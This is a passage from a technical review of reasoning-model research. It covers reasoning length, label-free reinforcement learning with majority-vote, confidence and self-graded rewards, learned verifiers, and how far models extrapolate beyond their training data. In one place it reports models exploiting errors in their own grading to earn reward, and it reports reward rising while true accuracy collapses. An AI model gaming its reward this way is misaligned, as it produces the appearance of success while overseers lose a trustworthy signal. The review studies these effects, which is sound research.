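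That comparison holds the question fixed, but it can't show that length causes scatter. A run may become long because the model struggled, which could also make its answer less predictable. Setting a larger reasoning budget comes closer to testing cause and effect. On the science questions, larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may give models more chances to backtrack and correct errors, though the developers have not published how the budgets work.

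Averaging answers over several runs reduced variance more reliably. With 320 samples per question from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

One paper finds that continued reasoning mostly improves answers, and the other that longer reasoning goes with more scatter. Both can be true, because scatter can grow while answers improve. Suppose every run on a question starts with the same wrong answer. If half of them find the right answer after more reasoning, accuracy rises from 0% to 50%, and with a simple right-or-wrong score, error-incoherence also rises from 0% to 50%. Zhou and colleagues follow the same traces over time, whereas Hägele and colleagues compare the outcomes of different runs. In both papers, the naturally long runs are a selected group, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen if a given run continued.

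### Claims of harmful overthinking

Selection effects also weaken much of the evidence that thinking too long makes models less accurate. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compared four models across areas of mathematics and found that longer chains often went with lower accuracy, but harder areas could cause both. *Re²* made a better comparison by sampling 128 answers to each problem, and longer answers were still less accurate. But the paper attributes this to poor starts, which make the model write more and seldom recover, so the extra length would not be what lowers accuracy.

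Survivorship can't explain a decline in performance when researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves and score every answer. Hägele and colleagues cite several studies in which extended reasoning lowered performance, including work by Gema and others on inverse scaling. They also cite a study by Ghosal and colleagues in which overthinking made answers more variable, but that study prolonged the reasoning by inserting tokens, which may not resemble what models do unprompted. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* found that thinking helped on tasks that reward computation but could hurt on those that mainly reward recognising a pattern. Harmful overthinking probably occurs, but how much it hurts depends on the task.

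Zhou and colleagues estimated the most that small models could gain on mathematics from stopping their reasoning at a better point. They used the answer key to stop each trace at its best checkpoint, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, and cut token use by 39%. Without the answer key, none of the 44 stopping rules they tried on the smaller model both raised accuracy and saved tokens.

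## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgement

RLVR needs an answer key or a test for every training problem, and most questions have neither. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that people can't simply write more keys, because expert answers are expensive and experts' feedback may no longer help a model that is about as good as they are. When people can't supply the answers, the reward has to come from the model itself or another model.

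Training software can reward answers that agree with most of the model's samples or that the model is confident in, or it can have a model grade written work. All of these methods replace ground truth with a judgement that may contain the same mistakes as the answers. A wrong reward can also do more damage than an ordinary self-check that spoils one answer, because it changes the weights and can affect every later answer.

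### A majority vote as the answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on a test's questions without using their answers. For each question, the software samples 64 answers from the model and treats the most frequent one as correct. Samples that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The software then uses 32 of the samples to update the model's weights with GRPO.

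Suppose six of ten samples for a question are right. The majority vote picks the right answer, and the average reward is 0.6. The six right samples get an advantage of +0.4 and the four wrong ones get −0.6, the same as they would with an answer key.

Now suppose three of ten samples are right, five share the same wrong answer, and two are wrong in different ways. The five samples with the popular wrong answer get +0.5, and the other five, including the three right ones, get −0.5. An answer key would have given the right samples +0.7 and the wrong ones −0.3. Training on the vote makes the popular wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely, so the wrong answer wins the next vote by a larger margin.

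He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate where this leads. If p is the current share of the majority answer, and training continues until it has fully adapted to that vote, the new share is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). The table shows the two cases, in percent, if that factor is 2.

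| Round | First case: right answer | Second case: right answer | Second case: popular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 85.7 | 12.0 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 88.9 |

Each round of real training moves the model only part of the way toward always giving the majority answer. Under a theorem by He and colleagues, that answer's share still approaches 100%, as long as the majority answer never changes and every update increases its share. They call this sharpening because it strengthens a preference the model already had.

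Researchers have proposed many fixes for training on majority-vote labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it meets strict criteria, because voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that voting discards everything about the samples except which answer won. Neither approach can reliably catch an error that most samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings in evidence from outside the model by using tools to check answers before the vote decides the reward. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

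### How much voting can teach

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each test. The table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training, in percent. GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
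| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024 after it was trained on its own judgement. The model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and already reasoned at length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also trained on its own judgement, did nearly as well on MATH-500 as when the researchers trained it on the true answers to the same questions.

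In one run, the trained model's single answers were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. If training had only made the model give its original majority answer to each question more often, its accuracy could not have risen above that of the original vote. Training on some questions must have changed the majority answer on others.

Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish and format an answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it got 71.2% right and averaged 624 tokens. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of prior knowledge about hard questions.

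They also explain why training can work when the vote is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0.

The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose that, of 100 samples, 17 share a wrong answer, 5 are right and 78 are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the 17 and gives the other 83 a reward of 0. This is correct for the 78, so 78% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only wrong answers. Giving every sample 0 would make 95% of the rewards correct, and the model would learn nothing from them.

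### Confidence as the reward

Confidence rewards need only the model's token probabilities, so unlike voting, they don't require final answers that a program can compare. One version rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Another rewards low average entropy, where entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A third, called self-certainty, rewards next-token distributions that are far from uniform.

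He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. The two entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text, because a phrase the model has already repeated several times is easy to predict. The model degraded more slowly when trained with majority voting or self-certainty, the fourth confidence reward.

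### When label-free training collapses

When a model was trained on its own majority-vote answers, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained on true labels. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

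The time to collapse depended heavily on the model. The share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero by step 40 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and by step 200 for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model. For a Qwen model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share stayed above 80% throughout. In a test of seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, the share fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary RLVR. He et al. therefore propose using the time to collapse to test which models are worth training, since measuring it takes little compute. They say the test needs no true labels, but they define collapse by comparing the rewards with the true answers.

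The theorem about sharpening does not explain such a complete collapse. If the majority answer to each question stayed the same, the model would end up about as accurate as its original majority vote. For nearly all rewards to become wrong, training on some questions has to make the answers to others worse. For instance, a model that gave the same answer to every question would always match its own majority vote and earn the full reward.

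Training remained stable over 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In further runs with different random seeds, it never collapsed on 32 problems and always did on 512. He et al. suggest that with few problems, the model memorises answers without changing its general behaviour. Training on the 40 problems of a single competition was also stable, which helps explain the good results of test-time reinforcement learning.

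### Gains from wrong labels and random rewards

He and colleagues also trained the model on 32 problems for which the majority vote was almost always wrong. The majority answer was never right after the first 100 steps, yet accuracy on other competition problems improved. Some of the improvement from label-free training therefore doesn't depend on correct labels.

Researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward to see how sharpening affects individual questions. For 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In a further experiment, training on any one of six problems that the model mostly answered incorrectly corrected its answers to two other problems. However, these were the same two that had been corrected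 in the first experiment. They may have been unusually easy to correct, so the result is weak evidence of how often training on wrong answers to one problem helps with another.

In 2025 Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards can raise scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 with true labels. The method often failed with Llama and OLMo models.

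Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a habit the Qwen model already had. The model often reasons by writing code, without running it, and its answers are more accurate when they include code. After training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Random rewards cannot favour code by themselves, since they are unrelated to what the model writes. Shao and colleagues trace the bias towards code to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move the model. This limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, and on balance it reinforces what the model already tends to write.

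A gain on a Qwen mathematics model is therefore weak evidence that a reward carries information about correctness. This makes some of the most impressive results for majority voting less convincing, because they come from these models. But majority voting also raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, which is harder to explain this way.

### Copying traces or checking answers

Developers can also train a model without rewards by fine-tuning it to copy successful traces from a stronger model or a search program. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* that, under certain conditions, this method uses test-time compute less efficiently than training with verification. They define verification as access to labels for whether the model's own attempts are right, or to a verifier trained on such labels.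 The theorem therefore concerns the value of ground truth and does not cover models that reward themselves.

The theorem uses a reward that increases with both accuracy and speed. A trace earns nothing until it reaches a correct solution and one point for every token of its budget after that. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a trace that finds the solution at token 2,000 earns about 6,000 points. The result depends on two properties of the base model:

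- Heterogeneity: for the same problem, the model's traces differ widely in the reward they earn, for instance because some reach the answer much sooner than others.
- Anti-concentration: with at least some fixed probability c, a trace does clearly better than the model's average on that problem.

The formal condition for anti-concentration is

P(r ≥ μ + σ√κ) ≥ c

where r is the reward of a trace, μ is the model's average reward on the problem and σ measures the heterogeneity. The number κ limits how much the expert that supplies the traces may differ from the base model.

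Let H be the token budget and n the number of training examples. In the worst case, copying falls short of the best such expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. With verification, the shortfall is at most proportional to H/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. If H and n are both 10,000, these expressions equal 100 and 1. If n grows in proportion to H, the gap between the two methods grows as √H.

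This is because the expert's traces, though all correct, vary so much that a model copying n of them doesn't learn which choices matter. A model trained on labels for its own attempts learns which ones worked, and anti-concentration means that some of them are good enough to learn from. But the guarantee weakens as c falls. Setlur and colleagues estimate c at about a quarter of the model's accuracy, so c is only about 0.005 for a problem the model solves 2% of the time.

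They tested reinforcement learning itself only on an artificial task, in which GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. As the budget grew, copying fell further behind the expert, while reinforcement learning with a learned verifier stayed close to the expert until the budget was much larger. When the base model's traces were very similar to one another, copying did better.

One experiment on MATH compared two ways of using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the first, the model was trained to copy traces that contained several wrong solutions followed by a right one. In the second, the model sampled independent answers, and a verifier trained on labelled attempts chose among them. The verifier method needed about an eighth of the test-time tokens and a sixth of the training data to reach the same accuracy. At 1,024 tokens, it was ahead by 4.7 points on the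 most heterogeneous problems and behind by 2.1 on the least heterogeneous. With the same number of tokens, it also beat s1, a model trained to copy traces from Google's Gemini.

The eightfold saving can't all be credited to the verifier, because these experiments also change how answers are generated. The copying models revise their answers in sequence, whereas the verifier chooses among independent samples, which Gu and colleagues found often do better than revisions.

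### Training a model to check

A model can also learn to be a better judge. In experiments by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models graded their own Countdown solutions, and the grades served as rewards. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. Around step 200, the models began to exploit errors in their own grading, but the grades then became more accurate again and true performance kept rising. The reward didn't use an answer key, but Countdown is a favourable case because checking a solution takes only a few sums. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model failed to learn with one of the two grading prompts tested.

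In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used true labels to train a model to judge its own answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem, and a program compares each answer with the answer key. The model then sees the question with one of its answers and must say whether the answer is right. It is rewarded for a correct verdict, not for solving the problem. Each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the model can't do well by always giving the same verdict.

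After 1,000 steps, models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve. The table gives the average percent accuracy over six benchmarks and the average number of tokens per answer. The last column shows results for models that alternated between the two kinds of training.

| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens | 22.7% |
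| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens | 40.3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge wrote about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve, but it did worse on some harder tests. On AIME 2025, it scored 11.7%, compared with 18.1% for the model trained to solve. Models trained to judge were better at continuing a solution in which the researchers had planted mistakes.

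Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check them. Their data support this for the two smaller models. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions rose from 45.6% to 46.0% after training to solve and to 62.3% after training to judge. But the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after training to solve and to 69.5% after training to judge, so training to solve helped almost as much. They did not test larger models or subjects outside mathematics.

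*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that judge each step of a trace, and proves how well these verifiers can learn if the model adapts to their verdicts. It treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately because wrong acceptances usually do more harm.

Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each next step right half the time. Without checking, it completes the proof correctly 0.1% of the time. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts per step, it succeeds 99% of the time. If the verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, the success rate is still 97%. If it instead accepts 10% of wrong steps, the success rate drops to 38%.

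A verifier that never accepts a wrong step may have to reject many good ones. Balcan and colleagues show that, for some classes of verifier, allowing one more wrong acceptance during learning can avoid arbitrarily many wrong rejections. Their guarantees rely on an expert who marks the first faulty step in each trace. Under stronger assumptions, a complete set of correct traces for each training problem can replace the expert, provided each problem has only a few correct traces.

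DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, applies a learned verifier to whole proofs. He et al. group it with compilers and proof checkers such as Lean, but it grades proofs written in ordinary language, so its verdicts can be wrong. Human experts first scored model-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek rewarded the verifier for predicting their scores. The verifier could correctly predict a low score but invent the flaw behind it, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the reported flaws were real. DeepSeek then rewarded the proof-writing model for proofs that the verifier rated highly and for assessing its own proofs accurately.

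Balcan and colleagues note that learned verification contributed to a gold-medal-level performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harder proofs took experts longer to score, so DeepSeek began to label new proofs by running the verifier many times and keeping only the objections that further checks confirmed. In the last rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. The system still depends on the early expert scores, but a proof with a flaw that the verifier consistently misses would pass every check and enter the training data labelled as correct.

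## What interpolation and extrapolation mean, and what controlled training shows

People train a model on a limited set of problems and then use it on others. The model interpolates if it succeeds on problems within the range of its training data and extrapolates if it succeeds on problems beyond it. Researchers disagree about how far language models extrapolate, partly because they define the range differently.

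Two examples help to compare the definitions. In the first, a model trains on sums of numbers with up to 10 digits and then correctly adds two 40-digit numbers. In the second, a model trains on many proofs, some using lemma A and some using lemma B but none using both, and then writes a correct proof that uses both.

### Five ways to define the range

In one definition, each training case is a point in space, and the range is the convex hull of these points, the set of all their weighted averages. On a line, the hull is the stretch between the smallest and the largest value. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that almost no new case falls inside the hull when the data have many dimensions.

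To see why, suppose a data set has 100 random points on a line. A new point from the same source lies between the smallest and the largest with probability 99/101, or 98%. If every point has 1,000 independent coordinates, the new point lies between the extremes in all of them with probability (99/101)¹⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion. It is even less likely to lie in the convex hull, which is smaller than the box formed by those extremes. Real images have thousands of coordinates, though not independent ones. Image classifiers therefore extrapolate, in the geometric sense, on nearly every test image, and they often classify it correctly, so this definition is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

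For text, the answer also depends on how we turn the text into points. If we represent the sum a + b as the point (a, b), most new seven-digit sums lie inside the hull of the ten-digit training set, and a 40-digit sum lies far outside. But a language model reads tokens, so we could instead represent a text as a list of zeros and ones that records which token is at each position. An average of different texts then contains a fraction, so it can't equal another text, and every text the model has not seen lies outside the hull.

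Machine-learning researchers more often ask whether the process that generated the training data could have produced the new case. If the process never generates numbers longer than 10 digits, it could not have produced the 40-digit sum. But if, after each digit, it adds another with probability one half, it produces a number of at least 40 digits about once in 550 billion draws. The sum is formally within the distribution, even though the training data almost certainly contains nothing like it.

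Under a third definition, a case is outside the range if it takes more steps than any training case. Under a fourth, it is outside if it combines known steps in a new way. Adding by hand requires only 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A large enough training set of ten-digit sums includes all of these facts and every way one can follow another, and the 40-digit sum just repeats them more often. Under the fifth definition, a case is outside the range only if it needs a kind of step that never occurs in training.

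| What the range contains | 40-digit sum | Proof from lemmas A and B |
|---|---|---|
| The hull of the training points | Extrapolation | Extrapolation, if the points encode tokens |
| Whatever the data-generating process can produce | Extrapolation, if the process stops at 10 digits | Interpolation, if the process often joins lemmas |
| Cases no longer than the longest training case | Extrapolation | Interpolation, unless the proof is unusually long |
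| Known combinations of steps | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
| Known kinds of step | Interpolation | Interpolation |

Two people can therefore agree on everything a model did and still disagree about whether it extrapolated.

### Why researchers make their own training data

All five definitions require knowing what the model trained on. Nobody outside the developer knows this for ordinary language models, and the developer may not know it in useful detail. Text from the internet surely contains some 40-digit sums. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, point out that researchers can't tell which basic skills such a model already has, so they can't tell what later training added.

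In controlled experiments, researchers train a small model from scratch on problems that a program generates. They then know how long the longest training problem is, which combinations occur and how often, and they can keep test problems out of the training set. The drawback is that these models are tiny by current standards and know only one family of puzzles.

Other experiments start from a pretrained model, usually one of the Qwen2.5 series, and control only the reinforcement learning. They can show that a test differs from the problems used in reinforcement learning, but not that it is new to the model.

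*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports the most pessimistic result for models trained from scratch. Its small models learned to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that ABCD becomes NOPQ, and the other shifts the letters' positions, wrapping around at the end of the string. The models were nearly perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on but nearly always wrong on a new combination of the two operations. They also failed on strings of a new length, including shorter ones.

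Shorter strings are no harder, so the failure on them suggests that the models had not learned the operations in a form that applies to any string. But if every training string has the same length, nothing in the data shows that length can vary. Whether models do better after more varied training is a separate question.

### Deeper problems

Zhang and colleagues used much more varied data. Their program generates a graph of quantities linked by arithmetic operations, then turns it into a word problem set in a zoo, a city's schools or a film festival. In a simple problem, for example, a city has 3 high schools, as many elementary schools, and 2 medical schools, and the task is to find the total. A problem's depth is its number of operations.

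A model with 100 million parameters was first trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. It was then trained with GRPO on about 200,000 more problems from one of four ranges of depth. A problem counted as solved only if every step and the final answer were right.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved nearly all problems with up to 10 operations at least once in 128 samples. It solved some with 11 to 14 and almost none with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the success rate in that range and on problems with 15 to 20, with gains of up to 42 points. Training on problems the model could already solve, or on problems with 17 to 20 operations, produced little progress, presumably because GRPO needs groups with both successes and failures.

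How much of this is extrapolation depends on which training stage the problems are compared with. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were outside the range of the first stage, but the second stage included them. The paper formally counts a problem as out of range only if it is deeper than every problem in every stage, so only the gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations, beyond the training maximum of 14, are extrapolation.

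Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions at each depth. The improvement shrank smoothly with distance from the depths used in reinforcement learning. This decline would be unexpected if the model had learned a procedure that works at any depth, so the result looks more like a skill that extends some distance beyond its training range.

With reinforcement learning fixed at problems with 11 to 14 operations, a larger share of hard problems in the first stage also always led to a better final model. Reinforcement learning itself added most when that share was moderate. At 20%, it raised success on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. At higher shares it added less, because the model had less left to gain.

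Two changes to the training helped further on the deepest problems. Spending part of the compute on ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations before reinforcement learning improved results by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised single-attempt accuracy by 4 to 5%. The step reward required access to the true graph, which is rarely available outside synthetic problems.

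### Familiar problems in a new setting

A problem can also be new because of its subject. To test this, Zhang and colleagues first trained the model on problems about zoos at every depth from 2 to 20, but only on the simplest problems about schools, with two operations. They varied the share of school problems from 0% to 10%. Reinforcement learning then used zoo and school problems equally, at all depths.

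Reinforcement learning failed to make the model good at school problems when they made up none of the first stage's training data, or only 0.1%. When they made up 1%, which is 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and the gains reached 60 points.

Because the reinforcement learning included deep school problems, this experiment shows when a model can learn in a new setting, not whether it succeeds there without training. Two further experiments come closer to the second question:

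- The first stage contained 1% school problems, all with two operations. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then carried over very little. Making 10% of the reinforcement-learning problems school problems raised success on them by 76 points.
- The first stage contained only 0.1% school problems, but at every depth. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then improved the school problems substantially.

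A few deep examples in the new setting thus helped more than many shallow ones. The model needed some examples of long chains in both settings, whereas a person who understood the arithmetic would treat "school" as just another word for "zoo".

### Why easy problems have to be in the mix

Hard problems may not be the best training data for learning to solve hard problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple task. The model receives a starting point and the links of two separate chains in scrambled order. It writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that is the end of the chain it started on.

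An untrained model may move forward, move back, or jump to the other chain. Suppose it moves forward 90% of the time and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. From five steps away, it finishes without jumping 59% of the time, so its chance of a reward is 0.59 + 0.41/2, or about 80%. From 50 steps away, that falls to 50.3%, barely better than chance. The reward for a long problem therefore contains almost no information about whether the model should move forward.

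The theorems make this precise for a transformer with one simplified layer. If a fixed share c of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to move forward with probability 1 − ε at every step, from any starting point. The training time needed grows at most in proportion to

n² / (c · ε²)

where n is the length of the chains. If no training problem starts within some fixed fraction of the chain from its end, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

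According to the theorem, the model will learn to follow the whole chain even if every training problem starts within a few steps of the end. This result depends on strong assumptions. Before training, the model must already be slightly more likely to step forward than backward. All chains must have the same length, so a longer problem is only one that starts further from the end. The proof also requires the training problems to be either quite easy or quite hard, although experiments suggest that this condition is unnecessary.

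Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the prediction on systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a model pretrained only on worked solutions to simpler problems of the same kind. The table gives accuracy in percent on the hardest level.

| Model | Level tested | Trained on that level only | Trained on all levels up to it | Trained on easier levels only |
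|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 | 52.9 | 96.2 | 91.6 (levels 1–10) |
| Synthetic pretraining | 20 | 43.2 | 84.8 | 78.7 (levels 1–17) |

A model that never trained on level 15 did far better on it than a model trained only on level 15. Another experiment kept the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, and including easy problems still helped, so variety alone does not explain the result.

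But models trained only on very simple systems of equations also failed on the hardest level, although the theorem might suggest they would succeed. The arithmetic task has features that the chains lack, such as variables that depend on several others, and very small systems may not teach a model how to handle them. Nobody has yet worked out the smallest set of training levels that is enough.

### A sound strategy that gave way

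A model can also learn a good method and then not use it on harder problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model a function's source code and an output, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. For example, the function might replace each digit with its distance from the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first. A two-digit input gives 22 if its digits differ by 2, so 20, 31 and 42 all work.

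The model can find such inputs either by deriving the digits from the code, as above, or by guessing whole inputs and checking each one. Going from four digits to ten raises the number of possible inputs from 10,000 to 10 billion. If only one of them is a solution, guessing becomes a million times harder, while a digit-by-digit derivation becomes only 2.5 times longer.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 18 functions, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits and two inputs to find. On six new functions with the same settings, it solved about 91% of problems and used derivation 85% of the time. They then tested it on problems with more inputs to find, longer outputs, or both, and on functions whose output differs in length from the input. A language model classified the traces, and its labels matched a person's on 96 of 100.

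Asking for more inputs had little effect on accuracy, which stayed above 80%. On the three harder sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. Its accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it reached the token limit.

The model had learned the right method and applied it to new functions, unlike the usual case in which a model finds a shortcut. Its choice between methods seems to have depended on superficial features of the problem. Before the trace began to analyse the function, a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state which method it would use, and did so more accurately than was possible from the function and test set alone.

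The remedy was to mix in an equal number of functions for which every output has exactly one input. These functions are less like the test, which requires several inputs, and they aren't consistently harder. On the length-changing functions, use of derivation rose from 48% to 92% and accuracy from 6% to 25%. Two repeats with new random seeds gave similar results.

Pang and Wang explain this by the credit that outcome rewards give to individual tokens. If p(s) is the chance of success from state s, the credit for token t is, on average,

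p(sₜ₊₁) − p(sₜ)

Over many traces, GRPO's shared credit averages to this quantity. A deduction that rules out most candidates greatly raises the chance of success, while one more guess hardly changes it. When only one input works, guessing almost never succeeds, and the gap in credit between the two methods widens. The explanation correctly predicted that a tighter token limit and extra constraints on the input would also encourage derivation.

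Using the wrong strategy explains only part of the failure. With the mixed training, the model used derivation in over 90% of cases and still got three quarters of the length-changing problems wrong. When three quarters of the training functions had a single input, it used derivation even more often but was less accurate, partly because it made more mistakes in the derivations.

The effect may also be less general than the title suggests. Pang and Wang chose this base model because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% within the training range, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after 20 steps of training, which left little to study. With a second set of functions, the model also did better on longer outputs and requests for more inputs.

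### Causal questions of another type

The experiments so far used test problems that were deeper, longer or in a new setting, but kept the same type of question. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) changed the type of question in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, which of them influence which, and all the probabilities. The model has to calculate the distribution of one variable.

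The questions come in three types. For a lawn with a sprinkler, an association question is how likely the grass is to be wet if someone sees that the sprinkler is on. An intervention question is how likely the grass is to be wet if someone turns the sprinkler on. A counterfactual question is whether the grass would have been wet if the sprinkler had been off, given what actually happened. Association questions require reasoning back from an observation to its causes, intervention questions require reasoning forward from a change, and counterfactual questions require both.

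Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on 8,000 problems of one type, then tested them on new graphs with questions of every type. They compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the correct answers. To count as correct, an answer had to match the true distribution to within 0.01.

For the two larger sizes, reinforcement learning gave better results on question types that were not in the training set. On the type the model had trained on, reinforcement learning was better for association and intervention but worse for counterfactuals. At 3 billion parameters, it was worse on all three types. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to add up the probabilities step by step but rarely succeeded, and after training it mostly stated an answer straight away.

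The comparison favours reinforcement learning for a reason unrelated to generalisation. The models trained with it wrote out their reasoning, while the fine-tuned models gave only an answer. Without any further training, the 32-billion-parameter model did better when it wrote out its reasoning than it did after fine-tuning to answer directly, so much of the advantage could come from the written steps. The models had probably also read about causal inference in pretraining, so a type of question absent from the last stage of training was probably not new to them.

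Reinforcement learning did improve the calculation. After training, the larger models more often summed out one variable at a time and made fewer errors such as treating an intervention as an observation. These skills are useful for all three types of question, which would explain why training on one type helped with another.

### Why repeating known steps can reach new lengths

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, give a theory for the case in which a long problem consists of familiar steps. The task takes T steps. The training data contain examples of each step but no complete chain and no question paired with its final answer. One model produces every step by reading the current state and writing the next k tokens. The paper proves that

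loss on the whole task ≤ C · k · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

where εᵢ is the model's average loss on step i and C is a constant that does not depend on T.

The proof works because a wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step. With 40 steps and an error rate of 0.1% at each, the chance of a wrong answer is at most 4%. LeCun's compounding formula gives almost the same number, 3.9%, so the theorem doesn't refute the compounding argument. It shows that, under its assumptions, a longer chain adds only the errors of its additional steps, even if the chain is longer than any in the model's training data.

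The theory also covers how much data the model needs. With T steps and n training examples per step, the part of the bound that comes from limited data is proportional to √(T/n). Going from 10 steps to 40 doubles this part, and using four times as many examples per step cancels the increase. If a separate model learned each step, this part would grow in proportion to T instead.

The result rests on four assumptions:

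- The state contains everything the next step needs.
- The correct next step is always determined by the state.
- The model always writes its most probable token.
- The steps of the long task come from the same distribution as the training steps.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. A 40-digit sum uses the same 200 facts as a 10-digit one, but to choose the right fact the model has to find, for example, the 37th digit of each number in a text longer than any it trained on. Finding the digits is part of the step, so the step is partly new. Liang and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by adding a term for each step that measures how far it differs from the training steps. If the model can't find the digits, these terms are large and the guarantee is useless.

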